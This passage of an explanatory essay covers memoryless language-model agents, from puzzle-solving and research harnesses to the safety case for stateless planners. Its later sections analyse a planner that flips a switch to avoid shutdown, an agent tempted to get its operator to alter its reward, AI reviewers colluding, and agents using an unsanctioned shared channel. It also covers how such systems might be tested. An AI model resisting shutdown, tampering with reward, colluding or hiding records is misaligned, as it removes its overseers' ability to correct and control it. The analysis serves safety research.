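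A short computer program can also solve the puzzle, and MAKER did not have to discover its strategy. Meyerson and colleagues set it up this way to separate carrying out a plan from making one. Their result shows that a model can follow a known plan for a million moves with almost no history, provided the whole state fits in a few lines of text.

### When every call makes the same mistake

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested a similar method on a puzzle with far fewer moves and found that it often failed. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them. They must swap sides by sliding forward into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. As before, the prompt includes a strategy and the model writes the next state.

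The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the puzzle. The voting method required a lead of 3 votes, as in MAKER, but did not discard suspicious replies.

| Model | n | Moves | Isolated steps | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
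| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Voting helps GPT-5.2 solve the puzzle reliably for n = 14 and n = 16, but even with voting it never solves n = 15, so length alone can't explain the failures. Pushkin and Abbé found that errors cluster at a few hard states where the model gives the wrong answer more than half the time, and there voting makes errors more likely. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, requiring a lead of 3 votes reduces the chance of choosing correctly to 23%, and requiring a lead of 10 reduces it to under 2%.

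At these states the model usually chooses a correct move but writes the resulting board incorrectly. For example, o4-mini tends to drop a checker from a long row of red ones, perhaps because checkers of the same colour look identical in the text. In Towers of Hanoi, every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but leave this for later work.

The proposed solution, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context. It first collects several independent answers from the model and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current state and from the state before it. LEAD discards any prediction from the earlier state that contradicts the move already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the remaining predictions.

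Starting earlier helps through self-conditioning, because a model that has just written a correct step is more likely to write the next one correctly. At the hardest state for GPT-5.2 with n = 15, the model was right 50% of the time when its prediction started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

GPT-5.2 was also an exception to the general advantage of isolated steps. On larger puzzles, it did better when each call made as many moves as the model could before passing on the state. Pushkin and Abbé think this worked because a call could start at an easy state and reach a hard one with several correct moves already written.

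Lookahead uses a lot of tokens. For n = 13, o4-mini used about 7.0 million tokens per attempt with lookahead and 1.5 million with voting. Voting also did better than lookahead in one case, Qwen3-235B with n = 14.

Pushkin and Abbé say the failures occurred because isolated calls can't recover from an error. A memoryless agent can recover from many mistakes if it sees the true state afterwards, but here each call sees only what the previous one wrote. A program that updated the board would have prevented most of these errors, but the experiment was meant to test the model without tools. Even with a correct board, a wrong move could be impossible to undo, since checkers can't move backwards.

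### Reports and files as memory

In many tasks, no short description of the current situation contains everything the agent needs. An agent researching a question on the web, for instance, has to keep what it has found. In *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the model does this by maintaining a report. In each round, the prompt contains the question, the report so far, and the last action with its result. The model then writes a new version of the report and chooses its next action. The next prompt contains the new report, but not the old one or any earlier search results.

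With the same training data, this agent averaged 49.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 36.5% for an agent that kept its whole transcript and had a larger context window. When Chen and colleagues added runs from the report-writing agent to the other agent's training data, that agent's average rose to 41.9%, so some of the difference probably came from better search habits rather than the missing history. But the method also helped models that weren't specially trained to use it. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online, it scored 12.7 percentage points higher than ReAct with o3 and 19.2 points higher with DeepSeek-V3.1.

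The fixed size of the prompt also allows very long runs. On 200 BrowseComp questions, accuracy rose from 5.5% with a limit of two rounds to 50.1% with a limit of 2,048. The paper's abstract instead gives 3.5% and 42.5%. With the highest limit, the agent used only 80 rounds on average.

Chen and colleagues compare their design to an MDP because each round depends only on the current prompt. But the report, which the model reads and rewrites in every round, is external memory. The agent made up of the model and its report therefore has memory, even though the model itself is memoryless within this loop. A report of 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, could in principle store about 16,600 bits, compared with the one bit the cart needed.

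The same is true of MAKER, whose written arrangement is its only record of the game. Twenty disks on three pegs can be arranged in about 3.5 billion ways, so the arrangement fits in 32 bits, and one more bit records whether the smallest disk moved last. These systems are memoryless only within each call. If the model leaves a finding out of its report or records something false, later calls have to work from the incomplete or false record.

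The memory can include more than text that the model wrote. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a harness for engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a loaded shell. The agent follows a plan of separate steps and saves its scripts, test results and diagnoses as files, much as a coding agent does when it resumes a project. Whenever the agent starts to write, verify or repair a step, the harness clears the transcript and builds a new prompt from the current step, the file locations and a list of the simulation's contents.

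A program generates that list from the saved simulation, so the list does not depend on the model's account of its own work. The model writes the diagnoses itself and can read them before a repair to avoid repeating a failed fix. Its transcript still grows between resets.

Lei and colleagues ran six problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs gave an acceptable answer. The prompt had about 11,000 tokens after each reset and never exceeded 55,000, even in a run with 1,144 calls. One run failed because units did not match between steps, which no check of a single step could have caught. The other failed run reported a stress with the wrong sign. Lei and colleagues did not compare their harness with one that keeps the full transcript, so their results do not show whether the resets improved accuracy.

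### How little an agent can keep

Chittepu and colleagues made that comparison for a different kind of memory. In their method, an ordinary Python program maintains the state. After each step it computes

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

from the old state, the new observation and the last action. The model sees the task and the new state but not the transcript. GPT-5.6 Luna, the language model that acted as the agent, also proposed and revised versions of the program φ. A search procedure then selected versions that kept the state small without losing more than a tenth of the agent's success rate on training tasks.

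The final programs ran three times on 254 new tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and ScienceWorld, which has simple science experiments. Agents with the compact state succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for agents with the full history. The 95% confidence interval for this difference of 1.7 percentage points is −1.8 to +5.3, so there was no clear sign that removing the transcript helped or harmed, though a small effect in either direction is possible.

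The state's contents mattered a great deal. A window of recent history about as long achieved only 71.9%. The search found no real saving in two of the ten types of task, where the program kept the last 40 steps. In BabyAI, however, a program that tracked the agent's position and where it had last seen its target shortened the average prompt by 95%, with no statistically significant change in success.

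Chittepu and colleagues hid one part of the state at a time to find out which parts the agents needed. Hiding records of progress lowered success by 36.1 percentage points. In a task that required cleaning an object and putting it away, hiding the record of which objects were clean reduced success from 73% to 4%. The agent found and cleaned the object, then kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps. Hiding the fields that described the goal made no measurable difference, because every prompt included the task description.

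A state that is enough for one model may not be enough for another, since a weaker model may need information that a stronger one can infer. But when Chittepu and colleagues used the ALFWorld programs with a different model, its success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with the full history, again within the margin of error.

### Secrets that a transcript leaves out

A full transcript can also lack information the agent needs. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses it letter by letter. A language model playing host can choose a word in its private reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn. At the next turn, the model's input contains the guesses and its public replies but not the word.

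In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent whose replies depend only on the transcript can't keep a secret consistently. Suppose the player has learned that the word is "_ A T", and the agent, as host, could have chosen either CAT or HAT. If the player guesses C, the two words require different replies. But the transcript is the same for both words, so the agent must reply with the same probabilities whichever it chose. It could avoid this by revealing the word earlier, but then the word would no longer be secret.

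The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same transcript. An agent that always chose CAT could play consistently without memory, because its policy would supply the same word at every turn. So could an agent that used a fixed rule to derive a different word from each player's opening message. The theorem therefore applies when the agent's policy and the transcript don't determine its choice of word.

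To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a specific candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word and others that fitted the transcript. The model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed. They repeated the test with a simulated patient whose illness a medical student has to diagnose. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that each model passed.

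| Model | Hangman, public transcript | Hangman, private memory | Patient, public transcript | Patient, private memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 76 | 2 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 98 | 26 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 92 | 12 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 100 | 14 | 56 |

The private memory was a short text, usually under 100 tokens, that the model rewrote after every turn. Four existing memory systems that store and retrieve information from conversations passed at most 14% of the Hangman tests. Keeping all of the model's private reasoning worked about as well in Hangman as the short memory but used roughly ten times as much text.

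Even with a private memory, Qwen3 32B passed only 18% of the patient tests, and it often revealed the illness during the conversation. The models did better when the harness required them to update the memory at every turn. When they could choose whether to update it, the pass rate in Hangman fell from 92% to 12% for Qwen3 32B and from 98% to 72% for GPT-OSS 120B.

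## What removing memory from a planner takes away and what it leaves

The systems in the previous section drop their history to save space or to avoid repeating old errors. Safety is another reason to build AI planners from short, separate calls. The hope is that if each call starts fresh and does one limited job, it can't develop a purpose that continues after the call ends.

### The case for calls that start fresh

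Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI could provide any service people want without a single agent that persists and pursues its own goals. Each service would do a job of limited scope and duration, such as translating a text or designing a part. Because memory is a separate component of a digital system, developers can have the system perform tasks without learning from one to the next, for instance by restarting it from a saved checkpoint. Drexler also expects fixed copies of a model to make "history-blind, single-move decisions" and lists such decisions among the conditions that make it harder for AI systems to collude.

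Drexler's later essays apply these ideas to language models. *Role Architectures* recommends treating each task as an independent trial that starts from the same parameters. In an essay on what he calls open agencies, he divides planning into roles. People supply goals as prompts, several models propose plans, other models criticize the plans, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, within limits on time and money. *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, adds that such a system can keep its knowledge from job to job without a lasting "self" with a drive to preserve itself.

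Drexler combines forgetting with other safeguards. People choose between plans, no single step has high stakes, and monitoring can lead to changes of plan. *Role Architectures* also accepts that some tasks need lasting storage, such as a library of designs that an engineering model keeps extending, and that this makes the trials no longer independent. It recommends storing information in a form people can audit, though this may make the system less capable. The 2019 report warns that closely linked services could start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build. *The Resource Frame* claims only that some highly capable systems can stay steerable, which is much easier to defend than a claim about all of them.

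How much of the safety in these designs would come from the forgetting?

### Objective, progress and plan

The objective, the progress made so far and the plan can each carry a purpose from one planning cycle to the next. The objective can be in the model's weights, its prompt or a reward function. The progress is in the state of the world, such as a half-built bridge or a loaded cart. The plan can be in memory, but a planner can also recompute it each cycle. The table shows what happens to the cart, when the planner can see its load, if we remove the objective, the progress or the plan before every move.

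| Removed before every move | Value from U |
|---|---|
| The plan, with all record of the past | 2.12 |
| The progress (the cart goes back to U, empty) | 0 |
| The objective (the agent tosses a coin) | 0.57 |

Losing the plan costs nothing, by the principle of optimality, and the same holds for longer projects. Suppose that nothing in a project depends on chance, that the last step earns 1 and ends the run, and that every other step earns 0. Let d(s) be the smallest number of steps that finish the project from state s. The optimal value is then

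V*(s) = γ^(d(s) − 1)

A planner that maximizes this value picks an action that leads to a state one step closer to the goal. A project of 1,000 steps therefore takes 1,000 calls to the planner, and no call needs a record of the others.

Besides the state, a model and a fixed objective, the planner needs precise enough value estimates. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value at the start of the 1,000-step project is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so even a tiny error in the estimates would hide the difference between a good step and a bad one. With γ = 0.999, the starting value is about 0.37.

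Replanning before each move can be safer than keeping a plan. Suppose the cart's wheels slip one time in ten, leaving it where it is. A cart that follows a fixed script of right, right, left, left delivers on the fourth move only if all four moves work, which happens 66% of the time. After a slip, the rest of the script no longer fits the cart's position. A planner that looks at the track before each move retries the failed move, and the slips lower its value only from 2.12 to 1.87.

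In an open agency, the objective is in the prompt. If a program sends the same goal with every call, the system as a whole pursues that goal for as long as the program runs. This is still better than a goal hidden inside one agent, because people can read the prompt and replace it. But every call also uses the same weights, so any preference training has left in them can affect every call, even with no memory between calls.

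Forgetting prevents a model from keeping one kind of purpose, the kind it picks at random during a run and records nowhere. The Hangman host in the previous section lost its secret word in the same way.

### Memory and planning horizon

Drexler's argument also depends on keeping tasks short, which limits the planning horizon rather than memory. The next table shows the effects of horizon and memory separately for a cart that starts at U. When two actions look equally good, the planner picks one at random with equal probability. We calculate all values with γ = 0.9, even for the planner that ignores later rewards, so that the values are comparable.

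| | Counts only the next reward | Counts all later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers the whole history | 0.84 | 2.12 |
| Sees only the present | 0.84, or 0 if the load is hidden | 2.12, or 0.96 if the load is hidden |

A planner that counts only the next reward has no basis for preferring one action over another until the cart is at M with a load, however much it remembers. Otherwise it moves at random, and its 0.84 comes from deliveries it reaches by chance. If the load is hidden and the planner has no memory, it always goes left at M because only left can earn 1, and the cart therefore never fills.

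A planner can do better with only a little foresight. One that counts the next two rewards gets 0.99, one that counts three gets 1.64, and one that counts four gets the full 2.12.

The planning horizon also determines whether a planner has a reason to protect itself or gain resources. Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that these aims help with a wide range of final goals. Drexler points out that the argument applies to goals that concern the future. A translation system whose only goal is to translate the current sentence gains nothing from still running tomorrow.

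A planner without memory can have such a reason if its horizon is long. We can read γ = 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance that the cart shuts down after each move. Suppose there is a switch at U that takes one move to flip and lowers the chance to one in a hundred for every later move. Once the switch is on, the value from U is

0.99³ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 24.6

Flipping the switch is therefore worth 0.9 × 24.6, or 22.2, compared with 2.12 for leaving it alone. A memoryless planner that can see the switch flips it at once, while a planner that counts only the next reward has no reason to, even with a perfect memory.

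*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, BoMAI, that can base its actions on its whole history but maximizes reward only within the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0 reward. The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then no reward is left in that episode for it to influence.

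Suppose each such episode with the cart lasts three moves, and the cart stays where it is between episodes. No plan starting from U earns anything in three moves, so the agent has no reason to load the cart for the next episode, even if it remembers a thousand earlier ones.

Cohen and colleagues point out two gaps in the simple argument for BoMAI's safety. Because the agent has to learn how the world works, it could wrongly believe that events outside the room affect its current rewards. It might also treat the number stored in the computer as its reward, and look for a way to get the operator to alter that number after leaving the room. Both beliefs could fit everything the agent has seen.

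Cohen and colleagues make such beliefs less likely from the start. A world model that needs ℓ cells of working memory to predict what happens during an episode gets a prior weight proportional to βˡ, with β below 1. They assume that an accurate model needs more cells if it also tracks how the agent's actions affect its rewards through the outside world. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent eventually uses only models in which it has nothing to gain outside the room, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The memory penalty applies only to the agent's world models, and the agent still keeps a complete record of the past. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to be practical.

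A system can have a long horizon even if each call has a short one. *Role Architectures* notes that proposing a long-term plan can be a short task. A call that writes a good 66-move script for the cart may finish in seconds, and its objective may not depend on whether anyone uses the script. But if something carries out the script, the system as a whole acts on consequences 66 moves away.

Limiting how far each call searches may not shorten the planner's horizon either. *The Fundamental Theorem* shows that a planner that already has the optimal values of all states can act optimally by comparing the results of a single step. If a network has learned these values, its weights already encode the long-term returns that a deeper search would estimate.

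### What a planner can't do without a record

A planner without memory cannot track hidden facts, learn from failures that left no trace in the environment, or reliably pursue goals that depend on counting past events.

Removing memory takes away some abilities that a safe planner needs. Keeping to a spending limit, for example, is a goal that depends on past events. If each call may spend up to 10 dollars and nothing keeps a total, 100 calls can spend 1,000 dollars without any of them breaking its limit. A planner that can't tell whether the job is finished may also start it again. Open agencies need budgets and feedback on results, so something in them has to keep a record. A program outside the model can keep the total and show it to each call. If the model can't change the total, it can't use the total to pass messages to later calls.

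### Rewarding and punishing others

A planner without memory also can't respond to how someone behaved earlier. This matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. The table gives one player's payoff in a round.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. In a long game between players with memory, cooperation can last. Suppose that both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. With γ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each. A player who defects in the first round gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a total of

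5 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 14

so neither wants to defect. The same threat works for any γ of at least 1/2.

Now suppose that one player remembers everything, the other has no memory, and no record of earlier rounds is visible. The memoryless player chooses with the same probabilities in every round, so defecting against them doesn't change their later choices. The player with memory therefore does best by defecting in every round. The memoryless player can predict this, and does best by defecting too. Cooperation fails, and each player gets 1 per round, or 10 in total.

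Not knowing what others did in the past would usually be a loss for people, but it could be an advantage for AI systems that are supposed to check each other. Two reviewers might let each other's bad work through, each expecting the other to return the favour. If neither can find out what the other did last time, neither can enforce the bargain. This supports Drexler's view that collusion is harder when decisions are made without access to history.

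The result depends on the players having no visible record of past moves. If a board shows the last round's moves, a memoryless player can cooperate when it shows that both cooperated, and defect otherwise. If the board initially shows that both cooperated, this rule carries the same threat as before, and both players can get 30 again.

It also depends on each player treating the other's choice as separate from its own. If both players are copies of one deterministic policy in the same situation, they always make the same choice. Whoever sets that policy does best by making both copies cooperate, just as the absent-minded driver's single plan has to cover both exits. Drexler discusses how superintelligent systems might collude because they reason alike, and he proposes, in part, using systems with different knowledge, abilities and roles. Removing memory alone wouldn't stop identical copies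 from colluding.

### Erasing the cart's bit

A cart with a hidden load gets 0 if its bit always reads 0 at M, while the best policy without a bit gets 0.96.

A single wipe does much less damage. It does the most when the loaded cart arrives at M on its way back. The agent reads 0 and goes right to L, where it writes 1 again, then goes left twice and delivers. This adds two moves, and if it happens on the first trip, the value from U falls from 2.12 to 0.81 × 2.12 = 1.72. At any other point in the four-move cycle, a wipe causes no delay, because the bit is already 0 or the agent doesn't need it before writing it again.

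How often we erase the bit therefore matters less than when. Number the cart's moves from 1, starting at U.

| When the bit is set to 0 | Effect on deliveries |
|---|---|
| Before every odd-numbered move | none |
| Before every even-numbered move | the cart never delivers |
| Before every fourth move | two moves lost in total |

The cart is at one end of the track before every odd-numbered move, and its position is all the agent needs there. Before every even-numbered move it is at M, where the agent needs the bit. With a wipe before every fourth move, the first wipe delays the cart by two moves. Every later wipe comes when the cart is at M on its way out and the bit is already 0. Regular resets can therefore leave a system's behaviour almost unchanged if the system can rebuild its record between them.

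Erasing memory can also make an agent do more than it should. In the version with one delivery, the agent at U uses the bit to determine whether it has finished. If someone wipes the bit after the cart has stopped, the cart sets off again and delivers a second load. Each further wipe causes another delivery.

### Testing a real system

A developer who calls a system stateless usually means the model keeps nothing between calls. To judge whether the whole system is stateless, we must list everything that one call can change and a later call can read. Files, reports and task lists are easy to find. Web pages and messages to other agents can also hold a record, as can people who act on a reply and later describe the result. *Role Architectures* gives the example of a system that reads the internet while people post its replies on pages it can reach.

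*Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) showed that language models can carry information between separate interactions in their own outputs, if those outputs later come back as input. Separation between agents can also fail. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unsanctioned shared channel, according to an investigation by the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research, summarized in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

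Training can also carry information from past runs into later ones. *The Resource Frame* describes fleets of AI systems in which each copy receives parameter updates based on what all the copies have experienced. No copy needs a lasting identity, but the updates give the fleet memory even if each copy forgets everything when its task ends.

A call that can only pick one of 16 listed plans passes on at most 4 bits through its choice, while a page of free text can hold thousands. But if later calls receive the last ten choices, they can get up to 40 bits, which is more than the one bit the cart needed.

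Resets can show which records a system uses. We can reset its memory or restore the world to its earlier state, changing only one at a time. Suppose two carts have each made their single delivery and stopped at U. One cart's agent sees the load and the bin, which is full after the delivery. The other cart's agent sees neither and relies on its private memory bit.

| Test | Agent that sees the bin | Agent that uses the bit |
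|---|---|---|
| Reset the memory, keep the world | stays at U | makes a second delivery |
| Restore the world, keep the memory | delivers once more | stays at U |
| Reset both | delivers once more | delivers once more |

The agent that sees the bin has no memory to reset, so its behaviour depends only on the state of the world. If a real system continues a half-finished project after a memory reset, the state of the world and the objective were enough to keep it going, so clearing its memory won't stop the project. Given the theorem about MDPs, we would expect this from a good planner, and it isn't evidence of a hidden record.

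Resetting the world is the better test for hidden records. If we return everything a memoryless system can see to its earlier state, the system must choose each action with the same probability as before. A difference means some record survived the reset, perhaps in a place nobody had listed. The test can take many runs because the system may choose at random. We would need about 400 runs before the reset and 400 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% in how often the system takes some action, at the usual 5% significance level.

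Finding no difference is weaker evidence. Wiping the bit had no effect when the cart was at either end of the track, and a tester who looked only there would have concluded that the agent didn't use it. The runs have to include situations in which a record would change what the agent should do, which for the cart means testing at M.

Neither reset shows where the objective is stored. To find out, we can change the goal in the prompt and leave the memory and the world as they are. An open agency should start working towards the new goal at once. If the system keeps working towards the old one, we can clear its records and try again. If it still pursues the old goal, that goal must come from its weights or from something we failed to clear.
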